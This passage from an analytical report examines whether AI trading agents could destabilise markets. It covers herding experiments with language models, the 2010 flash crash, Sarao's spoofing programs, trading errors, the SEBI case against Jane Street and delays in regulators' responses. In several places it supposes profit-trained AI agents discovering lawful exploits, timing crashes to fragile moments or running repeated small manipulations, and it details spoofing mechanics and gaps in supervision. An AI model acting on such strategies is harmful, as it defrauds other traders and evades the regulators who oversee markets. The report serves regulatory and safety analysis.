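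In one version, everyone knew there was news about the asset, and the best strategy was always to follow one's own signal. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the other version, the market maker didn't know whether there was any news, so the price adjusted slowly. The models followed their signals 97% of the time and the professionals 51%. Across the two versions, the models made the same choice regardless of their signals in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When that choice was to buy or sell, the models traded against the trend.

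The models' written explanations show that this result is less reassuring than it looks, because it came from a mistake. In nearly two-thirds of the explanations, the model worked out the asset's value from its own signal alone and ignored what the other trades implied. In one session, a run of sales had pushed the price down to 15.52. Two agents would have bought even on a bad signal, and one explained that the asset was worth 30 because it had a 30% chance of being worth 100. The agent had overlooked that the earlier sellers probably had bad signals too. Such buying would help to steady a falling market, but a firm that wanted to make money would try to correct the mistake.

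Hansen and Lee tested something close to such a correction. In the version with slow prices, herding was sometimes the best choice, because several purchases in a row could outweigh one bad signal. When the researchers alerted the models each time herding was the best choice, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Language models' low rate of herding is therefore not fixed, and training for profit could make them herd more.

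The experiment also defines herding narrowly, as a trader ignoring private information to follow others. Hansen and Lee say they did not study whether widespread use of similar models makes markets more correlated. A hundred firms could give their models the same news report. If every model followed that information faithfully, each model's behavior would count as rational in this experiment, even though all the firms would trade the same way.

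Another test by Hansen and Lee provides some evidence for Barr's worry about shared flaws. When they used red for the good signal and green for the bad one, every decision by Claude 3.5 was wrong, although the instructions explained the colours. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four models, was unaffected. Better models may make fewer such mistakes, but every firm using the same model could still make one at the same time.

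Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues found in *Ex Machina* that similar models don't always act alike. They had language models play investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund early. Each withdrawal makes staying less attractive for everyone else, so investors must guess what the others will do. When the fund's prospects were middling, identically prompted models formed different beliefs about one another, and only some withdrew. When each model received a slightly different private signal about the fund, their beliefs became more alike, and they withdrew or stayed much as economic theory predicts.

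Q-learning programs, by contrast, withdrew too often when the fund's investment could default, even when its prospects were good and staying would have paid more. A few bad outcomes from staying made them less likely to stay again, much as unlucky losses discouraged large trades in the collusion experiments. The programs learned to withdraw together even though they had no common supplier or instructions.

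In these experiments, herding depended on the type of AI system, the information it had and what its owner rewarded. The results give little support to the claim that AI traders will herd simply because they are AI. Trading alike can also be harmless, as in the earlier simulation where language models did so and kept the price close to fair value.

### Project Logos

Several central banks are now studying the question together. In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, announced *Project Logos* (2026), a collaboration with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Two months earlier, Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England's AI tests would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank also rejected the committee's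 criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

The Logos project will place language models in a simulated market as portfolio managers, who decide how to divide money between assets. Researchers will compare them under controlled conditions with managers that follow fixed rules, to see how the models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. According to a BIS project outline, the researchers will also examine whether the models amplify stress and which interventions change their behaviour. The planned outputs are the simulation, a framework for experiments and a report.

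The project is still under way, and no results appear to be public. Its design should suit questions about fund managers who all decide to sell the same asset. It is less suited to crashes that unfold in seconds, because portfolio managers make decisions more slowly than market makers. The published plans also don't mention training agents on profit, the step most likely to produce a lawful exploit.

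### From disrupted markets to a financial crisis

A market is disrupted when prices stop being useful or people can't trade at them. Hall notes that this is different from a financial crisis, in which banks and other institutions can no longer lend, make payments or meet withdrawals, but that it can cause one. If a share falls 10% and recovers within 20 minutes, for example, those who sold at the bottom lose money to those who bought, but most banks are hardly affected.

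Debt is the main link between a fall in prices and wider disruption. The earlier investor has £10,000 of shares and a £9,000 loan. If the price falls 15% before the lender can sell, the shares bring in £8,500, and the lender loses £500 if the investor can't pay the rest. A lender with 10,000 such customers loses £5 million. If it had only £4.5 million of its own capital, it is insolvent and may be unable to repay its own creditors. A later recovery in the share price doesn't help the lender, because it has already sold the shares.

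A longer disruption is therefore more dangerous than a brief one of the same size. A long disruption began without AI in autumn 2022, when British pension funds that had borrowed to increase their exposure to government bonds faced repeated demands for collateral as bond prices fell. Their forced sales pushed prices down further over several days, until the Bank of England began buying bonds.

Fear can spread the damage to institutions that are still sound. EconoTimes reports Barr's warning that AI agents might detect signs of strain at a bank and automatically move customers' deposits, which would leave the bank less time to respond. Experts interviewed for *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) cited technical obstacles and depositors' reluctance to move their money. A report by scientific advisers to the EU's systemic-risk board (ESRB, 2025) describes another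 possible trigger, in which users discover a flaw in an AI system they don't understand and all withdraw at once.

How to stop a run depends on whether the fear is justified. Hansen and Lee distinguish investors who copy a mistaken crowd from those who are right to follow it. Better information or a pause in trading may calm the first group. If a bank is insolvent, each depositor has good reason to withdraw, and withdrawals will resume after any pause unless somebody covers the losses.

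## What happened in the flash crashes and trading failures

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Researchers have studied this crash more closely than any other but still disagree about part of its cause. Later episodes hit government bonds, currencies, European shares and cryptocurrency. In most of them, much of the selling came from people and programs working as intended.

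### 6 May 2010 by the clock

Staff of the SEC and the CFTC released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The market was already under strain, according to the summary of those findings reproduced in a blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Investors were worried about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones share index had fallen about 2.5%. Much of the important trading was in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Waiting orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion.

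At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. The staff report did not name the company, but officials told the New York Times that it was Waddell & Reed. The company used an execution algorithm from Barclays and set it to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

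A target of 9% of volume normally limits price impact, because the algorithm sells slowly when few people are trading. But volume can rise without any increase in demand. Suppose 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then trade contracts among themselves until volume reaches 30,000 a minute, the algorithm sells 2,700 in the following minute, even though no new investor wants to buy.

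On 6 May, high-frequency firms were probably among the first buyers, and they built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce it. Volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster, and the E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes. Arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which pushed share prices down by about as much.

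In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Waiting buy orders fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, automatically paused trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

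Individual shares had a separate crisis from about 2:45. The fall in the index had triggered automatic pauses in many market makers' programs, and their staff had to decide whether to restart them. They wondered whether the prices were real, whether their systems could cope with the volume, and whether exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with positions they didn't want. Many cut back their quotes or withdrew. Some sell orders, including small investors' stop-loss orders, then had only stub quotes to trade against, which are token prices far from the market that market makers post to meet a duty to keep quoting.

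Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 a minute later (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. But over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

The Dow was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest, briefly erasing about $1 trillion of market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The main indices closed down about 3%.

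### How much the large order mattered

By the time of the pause, the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. According to the staff report, fundamental investors, meaning those building up or reducing a position rather than just passing contracts along, had by then sold more than 80,000 contracts net and bought about 50,000. Without the algorithm's share, sales would have been about 45,000, slightly less than purchases. This assumes that everyone else would have traded the same way, but it is good evidence that the order mattered.

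But the order's size alone doesn't explain the crash. Earlier that week, about 2.4 million E-minis traded per day on average. If daily volatility was around 2%, the square-root rule for price impact predicts that selling 35,000 contracts would lower the price by 2% × √(35,000/2,400,000), or 0.24%. The actual fall was about 20 times as large. Some of the difference comes from the speed of the selling, which the rule leaves out, and much of the rest presumably came from other traders' selling and the lack of bids.

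The algorithm kept selling after the pause. It sold the remaining 40,000 or so contracts by about 2:51, while prices were rising rapidly. It sold at least as fast during the recovery as it had during the crash, but more people were now willing to buy.

Researchers have also disagreed about how aggressively the algorithm sold. The market data firm Nanex said the algorithm only placed offers and waited for buyers, which would make it harder to blame. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who obtained Waddell & Reed's trading records, found that about half of its sell orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price, and half were market orders, which accept whatever bids are available.

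The sale appears to have been legal. A fund worried about Europe reduced its risk using a common type of algorithm with a careless setting.

### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (a separate study with the same main title), examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. Their records identified the accounts on both sides of each trade, more than 15,000 in all. They classed accounts as intermediaries if they bought and sold throughout the day but kept small holdings. They called the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 189 on an average day, Market Makers. They used only the three earlier days to classify the intermediaries, so that neither group was defined by how it behaved in the crash.

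The 16 accounts took part in about 34% of trading volume on the earlier days and 29% on 6 May, so they looked like a large source of liquidity. Yet their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and those of the Market Makers never exceeded 1,500. Fundamental investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other fundamental investors would buy, and the two groups of intermediaries together could hold less than a fifth of that. Other traders bought most of the rest, probably while selling shares.

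Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether the intermediaries had changed their behaviour. For each second, they compared changes in a group's holdings with current and recent price changes. As prices fell on 6 May, this relationship stayed much the same for the High Frequency Traders but changed significantly for the Market Makers.

The study's tests describe how holdings and prices moved together. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusions from them, so the study doesn't establish that high-frequency trading was harmless. A strategy can also become more harmful without changing, because the market changes. Selling 2,000 contracts to get back under a limit is routine when billions of dollars of bids are waiting, but much less so when most of those bids have gone.

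The study also found that the High Frequency Traders were unlike traditional market makers. On the three ordinary days, they accounted for about 34% of purchases that accepted a waiting offer, but 58% of the last 100 contracts bought before the best offer rose and only 15% of the first 100 afterwards. They tended to buy just before the price rose and sell just before it fell, so slower traders who left orders waiting were likely to lose money to them. This gives slower traders a reason to cancel their orders when prices start moving quickly.

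The staff report based part of its account on an early version of the study, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, so the report's agreement with the study is not independent confirmation. The data also cover only orders that traded, so they omit cancelled orders, which became important five years later.

### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 the CFTC (2015) announced that it was suing Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London through a company with no other employees. It alleged that his spoofing had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash.

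The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes Sarao's main program. It usually placed four to six very large sell orders at neighbouring prices, starting at least three or four price steps above the best offer. Other traders could see the orders because the exchange displayed ten price levels on each side. Whenever the market moved, the program moved the orders too, so they stayed visible but rarely traded. On the complaint's 12 example days, his sell orders at times made up as much as 40% of all sell orders in the market. He bought while the orders held the price down, or profited from positions he had already sold.

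Sarao later accepted the findings in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016). They include emails from early 2009 in which he told a programmer that he wanted to "spoof [the market] down". He switched the program on 3,653 times between 2010 and 2015. It placed 19,888 orders, of which only 90 traded even in part, and made him at least $9.7 million.

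From 2012, after the crash, Sarao used another program that turned a rule against its purpose. At the CME, orders at the same price trade in the order they arrived, and a trader who increases an order's size goes to the back of the queue, which most traders want to avoid. When others joined the queue behind one of Sarao's spoof orders, his program added one contract to the order, which moved it behind theirs and made it less likely to trade. Changing an order's size is legal, but Sarao's intention made it spoofing, and his emails helped prove that intention.

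Sarao pleaded guilty on 9 November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, according to Greenberg Traurig's *The US Attorney, CFTC, and Navinder Sarao* (2016). The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that in the civil case he had to pay a penalty of about $25.7 million and give up another $12.9 million. He admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010 (CFTC 2016), and adding to an extreme imbalance in the order book. He did not admit that the market would have held up without him, and because both cases ended without a trial, no court had to test that claim against rival evidence.

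Sarao may have influenced the market that day because traders respond to imbalances in the order book, as Cartea and colleagues found on Nasdaq. Experts working for the government found that large imbalances significantly affected later prices, even several steps away from the best offer. Prosecutors said Sarao's program ran for more than two hours, until about 2:40 p.m.

Aldrich and colleagues tested the idea using the full order book, timed to the millisecond. They found that sell orders had built up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the market, which fits what Sarao was doing. But across a variety of sample days, imbalances that far from the market had little or no relation to later price changes. They concluded that Sarao was "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash, and that the large order in an already nervous market was enough to explain it.

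The figures in the consent order support the same conclusion. While Sarao's main program was running, the E-mini fell by slightly more than one price step on average, or about 0.025%. The crash was about 200 times as large. In the feedback model, where each 1% fall leads to a further fall of *k*%, *k* would have to be about 0.995 for a 0.025% fall to grow into the crash. With *k* at 0.9, it would have grown to only 0.25%. Sarao also used the program on the two days before the crash and on hundreds of days afterwards.

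None of this completely rules out Sarao as a cause of the crash. His orders could have had a larger effect than average that afternoon, when traders were nervous. They might also have driven buyers away, which would have raised *k* and left the market weaker when the large order arrived. Aldrich and colleagues concede that if some trading programs were watching for distant imbalances, nobody can now disprove that they reacted to the one he created. Analysts can't inspect the programs that were running that day or rerun the day without him. Aldrich and colleagues argue that even if his orders were decisive, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

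### What ended the fall

The staff report attributes the recovery partly to the five-second pause. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders could enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place, and the exchange then reopened the market with an auction. This gave buyers a moment to enter the market without racing the sellers.

Aldrich and colleagues found another possible explanation. Reports of some trades in the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 began arriving late at about the time the crash started, so traders saw increasingly old prices mixed with new ones. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to mark those trades as late, and the recovery followed almost at once. The confusing data may have driven traders away, and they may have returned once the marks made it clearer. But very rapid trading can also cause late reports, and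 the pause may even have allowed the data to catch up. Aldrich and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

They also compared 6 May with 9 August 2011, another day of severe stress, when the CME handled a record number of messages. The E-mini followed a similar path that afternoon but did not crash. Heavy message traffic and frightened investors are evidently not enough by themselves to cause a crash.

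### Errors at Knight Capital and Citigroup

The causes of some later failures were much clearer. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital was due to start using new trading software on eight servers, but a technician had not copied it to one of them. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, the new software used a setting that had formerly switched on a function Knight had abandoned in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened, the server without the new software ran the old function, which kept sending orders because it could no longer tell when a customer's order was complete.

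Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Its staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working, which made them run the old function too. After about 45 minutes, Knight held roughly $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. Some share prices moved by over 10%, but the market as a whole did not crash. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The SEC fined the firm $12 million for inadequate risk controls.

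Citigroup's mistake on 2 May 2022 had a wider effect on prices. A trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered 58 million as the number of units, creating an order worth $444 billion. According to notices that UK regulators published in May 2024, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion and let $189 billion through to an algorithm that would sell it over the day. The trader had dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling.

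The algorithm correctly followed a valid instruction to sell far too many shares, and it sold $1.4 billion of them before the trader cancelled the order. Trading was thin that day, a public holiday in Britain. Stockholm's main index fell about 8% in roughly five minutes, then quickly regained most of the loss. Citigroup lost about $50 million on the trades, and regulators fined it £61.6 million for weak controls.

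### Treasuries in 2014 and sterling in 2016

On 15 October 2014, prices swung sharply in the market for US government bonds, one of the most liquid in the world. Weak retail sales figures had come out at 8:30 a.m. in New York, but the sharpest move began at 9:33, when bond prices suddenly rose. The yield on ten-year bonds, which falls as their price rises, dropped by about 0.16 percentage points and returned to its earlier level by 9:45. A joint report by five American agencies, published in July 2015, found no single cause. Before the move, dealers and automated firms had reduced the amounts they offered, which left fewer orders waiting, while trading volume rose. Kirilenko and colleagues remark that the crash of 2010 had seemed isolated before this event.

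Sterling fell by about 9% against the dollar just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016. Most of the fall happened in less than two minutes, and most of the recovery took about ten minutes. A committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements reported three months later that several ordinary pressures had combined at a time of day when few experienced currency traders were at work. Dealers who had sold options needed to limit their losses by selling pounds as the pound fell, and stop-loss orders added to the selling.

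A safeguard may have made this worse. The CME paused trading in sterling futures soon after sterling began to fall, but the much larger market in the currency itself stayed open. Some traders and programs relied on the futures price as a guide and stopped offering to trade when it disappeared. In 2010, prices had recovered after a pause on the same exchange.

### Crypto on 10 October 2025

The largest recent cascade began on the afternoon of 10 October 2025, when President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Cryptocurrency prices were already falling, and within about half an hour bitcoin had dropped by more than a tenth and many smaller coins by over half. Crypto exchanges let customers borrow many times their own stake, and they close a position automatically when the stake runs out. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of positions closed this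 way within a day. That figure includes the borrowed money, so customers' losses were smaller.

Some exchanges ran short of money to cover customers who owed more than they had. To cover the shortfall, these exchanges closed other customers' profitable positions. Traders who had bet on a fall to offset losses on their other holdings lost that protection.

The longest argument was over how Binance, the largest exchange, priced collateral. It valued some tokens by their price in its own order books. One of them, meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents there while staying much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Customers who had used such tokens as collateral lost their positions, and Binance paid about $283 million in compensation. Some traders alleged a deliberate attack on the pricing method, which Binance had already said it would change. Binance replied that the tokens fell furthest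 after the wider market had reached its low, so they could not have started the crash. The alleged attack would resemble Eisenberg's trade against Mango Markets, except that it would have pushed the price of collateral down instead of up. It appears to remain unproved. No public authority seems to have published an investigation comparable to those into the earlier crashes.

### The episodes compared

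The table measures recovery time from the low point. For 2010, that time depends on which starting level the price had to regain. Aldrich and colleagues date the E-mini's recovery to 2:55, and the staff report dates it to 3:08.

| Episode | Main cause | Minutes to the low | Minutes to recovery | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares and futures, 6 May 2010 | Lawful order in a weak market; unlawful spoofing of disputed importance | About 4.5 | 10 to 23 | About $1 trillion of market value, briefly |
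| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Error | No market-wide low; stopped after 45 | Varied by share | Over $460 million to Knight |
| US Treasuries, 15 October 2014 (prices rose) | Unexplained by any single cause | About 6, to the peak | About 6 | No published total |
| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | No single cause; lawful hedging and stop-loss orders in a thin market | Under 2 | About 10 for most of it | No published total |
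| European shares, 2 May 2022 | Error | About 5 | Minutes, for most of it | About $50 million to Citigroup, plus fines |
| Crypto, 10 October 2025 | News, then lawful forced sales; some claims disputed | About 30 | Hours, and only partial | Over $19 billion of positions closed |

The losses measure different things, so they don't rank the episodes.

Several of these crashes arose from precautions. In 2010 the fund was hedging, its algorithm capped its share of trading volume, the high-frequency firms were obeying limits on their holdings, and the market makers' programs stopped trading, as programmed, when prices looked wrong. Each precaution protected the firm that took it, but together they produced many sellers and almost no buyers. An investigator of such a crash may find no single culprit, or may find someone whose conduct was illegal but not decisive.

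The disruptions caused by errors were easier to explain, and Knight and Citigroup both identified their own mistakes quickly. The official reports on sterling, the 2010 crash and Treasuries took three, five and nine months respectively, and the allegation against Sarao came nearly five years after the 2010 crash.

### Whether accidents say anything about strategic agents

One could reasonably object that this history has little to do with AI discovering exploits. None of these investigations found an AI system that had discovered an exploit or learned to cause a crash. Sarao's programs did what he had asked programmers to make them do. Most prices recovered within minutes. The firms that made the errors lost money, so an agent trained on their results would learn to avoid those errors.

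Profiting from the 2010 crash by causing it would not have been easy either. An E-mini contract was worth about $55,000, so someone who bought at the bottom and sold after a full recovery would have earned around $2,700 a contract, or $2.7 million on 1,000 contracts. But fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained in the market at 2:45:28, so a bid for another 1,000 would have nearly doubled them and might have ended the fall early. An agent that had sold 35,000 contracts to start the crash would have needed to buy them all back before the price recovered. A derivative that settled at the end of the day would not have helped much either, because the crash was over by about 3 p.m.

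A low rate of accidental crashes doesn't limit the rate of deliberate ones, because an agent can choose to act when a market is fragile, while accidents happen at random moments. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a market is fragile 1% of the time and ten firms a year make a serious error in it. An error will then hit a fragile moment about once in ten years. An agent that makes ten attempts a year, and correctly recognises a fragile moment in half of them, will hit five a year. Some of the warning signs are also visible to everyone. On 6 May 2010, more than half of the buy orders had disappeared before the large sale began.

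That reply shows that an opportunity exists, but not that a strategy for exploiting it would be profitable. The comparison with August 2011 suggests that fragile moments are hard to recognise, even for researchers with complete data and years to study it. Failed attempts also cost money and may alert rivals and investigators. These obstacles are smaller in the crypto market, where traders borrow more heavily and forced sales are more predictable.

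Sarao's career suggests that an AI agent is more likely to do harm through small, repeated manipulations than by setting out to crash markets. He made about $40 million by trading E-minis on more than 800 days, with help from price movements too small for most people to notice, and the public learned of it only in 2015. An agent trained on profit could find a similar strategy much more easily than one that depends on a rare collapse. Whether such a strategy could also cause a collapse that neither the agent nor its owner intended depends on whether Sarao's trading contributed to the crash on 6 May, which researchers have not settled. Manipulations like his have little effect on the market's stability if Aldrich and colleagues are right, but if the government's experts are right, he helped to bring down the whole market for half an hour while seeking only a few extra dollars a contract.

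## How long regulators take to respond

Navinder Sarao had been spoofing the E-mini market for at least five years when the CFTC sued him. Faster investigators might have stopped him years earlier, but no regulator could have intervened during the crash of 6 May 2010, which was over in about half an hour.

### Four delays

A regulator has to notice that something is wrong, understand the cause, decide what to do and then do it. If a strategy causes harm at a steady rate *h* until the regulator stops it, then

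total harm = *h* × (time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act)

In a hypothetical example, a fast strategy costs other traders £5 million a minute, and a slow one costs them £1 million a trading day.

| | Fast strategy | Slow strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1 minute | 200 days |
| Understanding | 60 minutes | 150 days |
| Deciding | 20 minutes | 40 days |
| Acting | 4 minutes | 10 days |
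| Total harm | £425 million | £400 million |

Halving the time the regulator takes to notice saves £100 million in the slow case but only £2.5 million in the fast one. Most of the fast strategy's harm happens while the regulator is investigating, so the regulator could save £300 million by halting the trading first and investigating afterwards. This would sometimes stop innocent trading, but if each mistaken halt costs £10 million, halting first is worthwhile when more than about one alarm in 31 is real.

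In practice, the rate of harm varies. A cascade speeds up and then ends by itself, so a fast strategy that stops after ten minutes does its £50 million of damage whatever the regulator does. Slow strategies can last for many years. The gap in Rule 10b5-1, for example, stayed open from 2000 to 2022.

### Jane Street's trades in India

Jane Street, a New York trading firm, made $4.3 billion from trading in India in just over two years, according to Fortune (2025). On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) barred four of the firm's companies from the market and ordered them to deposit 48.4 billion rupees, then about $570 million, which it called unlawful gains. SEBI issued this interim order before finishing its investigation or hearing the firm's defence. Jane Street denies manipulation, and SEBI has not alleged that an AI devised the trades.

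In the order, which the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces, SEBI concentrates on 17 January 2024. Options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares, expired that day. About 1.6 million people and firms traded them, and SEBI calculates that this trading was equivalent to 353 times the value of trading in the shares themselves. A large derivatives market therefore depended on prices from a much smaller one. SEBI describes the firm's trading as follows:

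| Time | Bank shares and their futures | Index options |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:47 | Bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth (about $525 million) | Built a bet on a fall, equivalent to selling 321 billion rupees of shares |
| 11:49 to 15:30 | Sold nearly all of them, at a loss | Closed some positions and let the rest expire at a profit |

The firm made 7.35 billion rupees on the options that day. SEBI says the morning purchases held the index up, so that Jane Street could buy puts (options that gain when the index falls) cheaply and sell calls (which gain when it rises) at a high price. The afternoon sales then helped push the index down.

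SEBI found this pattern on 15 days. It says that on three others the firm traded heavily near the close to move the price at which its options would settle. Over the 18 days, Jane Street made 44.7 billion rupees on Bank Nifty options and lost 2 billion on the shares and futures. SEBI also alleges that the firm traded this way near the close on three more days in May 2025, using options on the Nifty, a broader index.

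### Manipulation or arbitrage

SEBI infers the firm's purpose from its trades, on the balance of probabilities, because it has no messages like those in which Neil Phillips described his aim. SEBI argues that buying so many shares and selling them within hours made little economic sense by itself, and that the firm kept doing it although these trades lost money. India's rules forbid manipulating a benchmark price, and its Supreme Court held in 2018 that intentionally trading at a loss is not genuine dealing.

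In a message to staff in July 2025, Jane Street described its trading as basic index arbitrage. Selling a call and buying a put with the same exercise price has the same result as selling the index. If buyers push up the price of calls, a trader might be able to buy the shares at 46,500, sell the index through options at 46,600 and keep the difference. On this account, the morning's share purchases and options trades were two halves of one transaction that brought prices into line. An arbitrageur would also have an ordinary reason to sell the shares on the day the options expired.

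The size of the options position weakens this defence. In pure arbitrage the two positions are the same size, but SEBI says the options position was 7.3 times as large as the share purchases. That would leave about 86% of it as a bet on a fall in prices. Such a bet is lawful by itself, so the dispute is about whether the firm bought the shares to get a better price on the bet.

SEBI's measure of price impact is also weaker than it looks, because it shows that Jane Street was buying aggressively but not how far it moved the index. SEBI took the difference between each trade's price and the previous trade's price, then added up the differences separately for Jane Street and for everyone else. By this method, Jane Street's share purchases on the morning of 17 January raised the index by 49,048 points and everyone else's trades lowered it by 49,194, although the index stood at only about 46,500.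 If a share's price alternates between £10.00, when someone sells, and £10.02, when someone buys, a trader who makes 100 of those purchases gets a score of plus £2, even though the price never leaves that range.

Jane Street's lawyer told India's Securities Appellate Tribunal in October 2026 that the bank shares rose when the firm sold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). SEBI's own data show ICICI Bank's shares falling slightly on the morning of 17 January while Jane Street was buying. SEBI replies that they would have fallen further without the purchases, which may be right but can't be tested directly.

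Jane Street's use of an Indian company comes close to a lawful exploit, whatever the tribunal decides. India bars foreign portfolio investors from buying and selling the same shares within a day. Jane Street made those trades through the Indian company, which SEBI says let the group carry out the scheme "without specifically flouting" the regulation.

### Where the time went

| Delay | Period | Length |
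|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 31 August 2023, the first day in the order, to April 2024 | About 7 months |
| Understanding | April 2024 to 4 February 2025, when a SEBI team reached a preliminary view | About 10 months |
| Deciding | 4 February to 3 July 2025 | 5 months |
| Acting | 3 July 2025 | Immediate |

SEBI began its inquiry because of newspaper reports. Jane Street had sued a rival firm, Millennium, for allegedly stealing a secret trading strategy, and a court hearing revealed that the strategy involved Indian options. By then Jane Street had made about 29 billion of the 48.4 billion rupees. It made another 16 billion between April and July 2024. SEBI lists no further days until May 2025, but it examined mainly the firm's most profitable days, so there may be others.

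More data might not have sped up the second stage. Jane Street says that the exchange and SEBI's own surveillance department both examined its trading in late 2024 and found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). By February, a new SEBI team had reached the opposite view after studying largely the same period.

On 6 February 2025, SEBI had the exchange warn Jane Street to stop the pattern. SEBI alleges that the firm made another 3.7 billion rupees in May by trading near the close in futures but not in shares, which made it appear to comply. If so, the warning had much the same effect as the patches in the SocioHack experiment, where later plans kept an exploit's mechanism but changed its form.

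Jane Street deposited the money, which ended the ban, but as of October 2026 it had not resumed trading in India. Its appeal has so far been about access to documents. SEBI told the tribunal on 6 October that the firm had enough material and should explain its trading, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). On 9 December the tribunal ordered SEBI to hand over missing trade and order logs, along with anonymised details of the orders on the other side, but refused the firm's requests for complaints and internal deliberations. Joshi's *SAT directs SEBI to share missing trade logs* explains that SEBI had argued its investigation had not yet reached the stage of formal charges. More than three years after the first trades, no tribunal has ruled on whether they were manipulation.

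Others may have found the same opportunity. *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that SEBI acted against two related Indian entities in September 2026. SEBI accused them of distorting prices through futures trades to profit on options in smaller shares.

### What supervisors can see

The most ambitious trading record is probably the US Consolidated Audit Trail. It tracks every order in shares and listed options from entry to trade or cancellation, and links each order to a customer identified by a code. The SEC ordered the industry to build it in 2012, after its staff took months to reconstruct the 2010 crash. Firms began reporting to it in 2020, and it was not complete until 2024.

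Firms must report each day's orders by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. Under the original plan, regulators can search the uncorrected reports from noon that day, and they get a corrected version that links related orders on the fifth trading day after the orders. That delay matters little in a case like Jane Street's, which took ten months to understand. In a crash, regulators can use the record only afterwards. Exchanges watch trading as it happens, but each sees mainly its own market.

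A strategy that spans several markets is harder to spot because each part can look ordinary. The audit trail leaves out futures, which the CFTC supervises, so it would not have covered the E-mini sale that preceded the 2010 fall in share prices. India has one regulator for both shares and their derivatives, and the exchange could see Jane Street's trading in both, but the inquiry was still slow.

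Responses take even longer when a case crosses borders. More than 120 regulators have signed an international agreement to share information, but they still have to request it from one another and wait, and money can move before they receive it. Jane Street's companies in Singapore and Hong Kong had made about 327 billion rupees in India, but the group's foreign investors held an average of about 156 billion there in early 2025. SEBI concluded that profits had left the country, and gave the risk of losing the rest as one reason for acting before it finished its investigation.

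### Emergency powers

Regulators and exchanges have some powers that they can use without first writing a rule or winning a case.

| Power | Example | Grounds for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending trading | The SEC suspended trading in 15 companies' shares on 26 February 2021, after suspicious trading and social media activity | The public interest and investor protection |
| Banning short sales (sales of borrowed shares) | The SEC banned them in 799 financial companies from 19 September to 8 October 2008 | A market emergency |
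| Product intervention | The EU's markets authority, ESMA, banned the sale of binary options to retail investors from 2 July 2018 | A significant threat that existing rules don't address |
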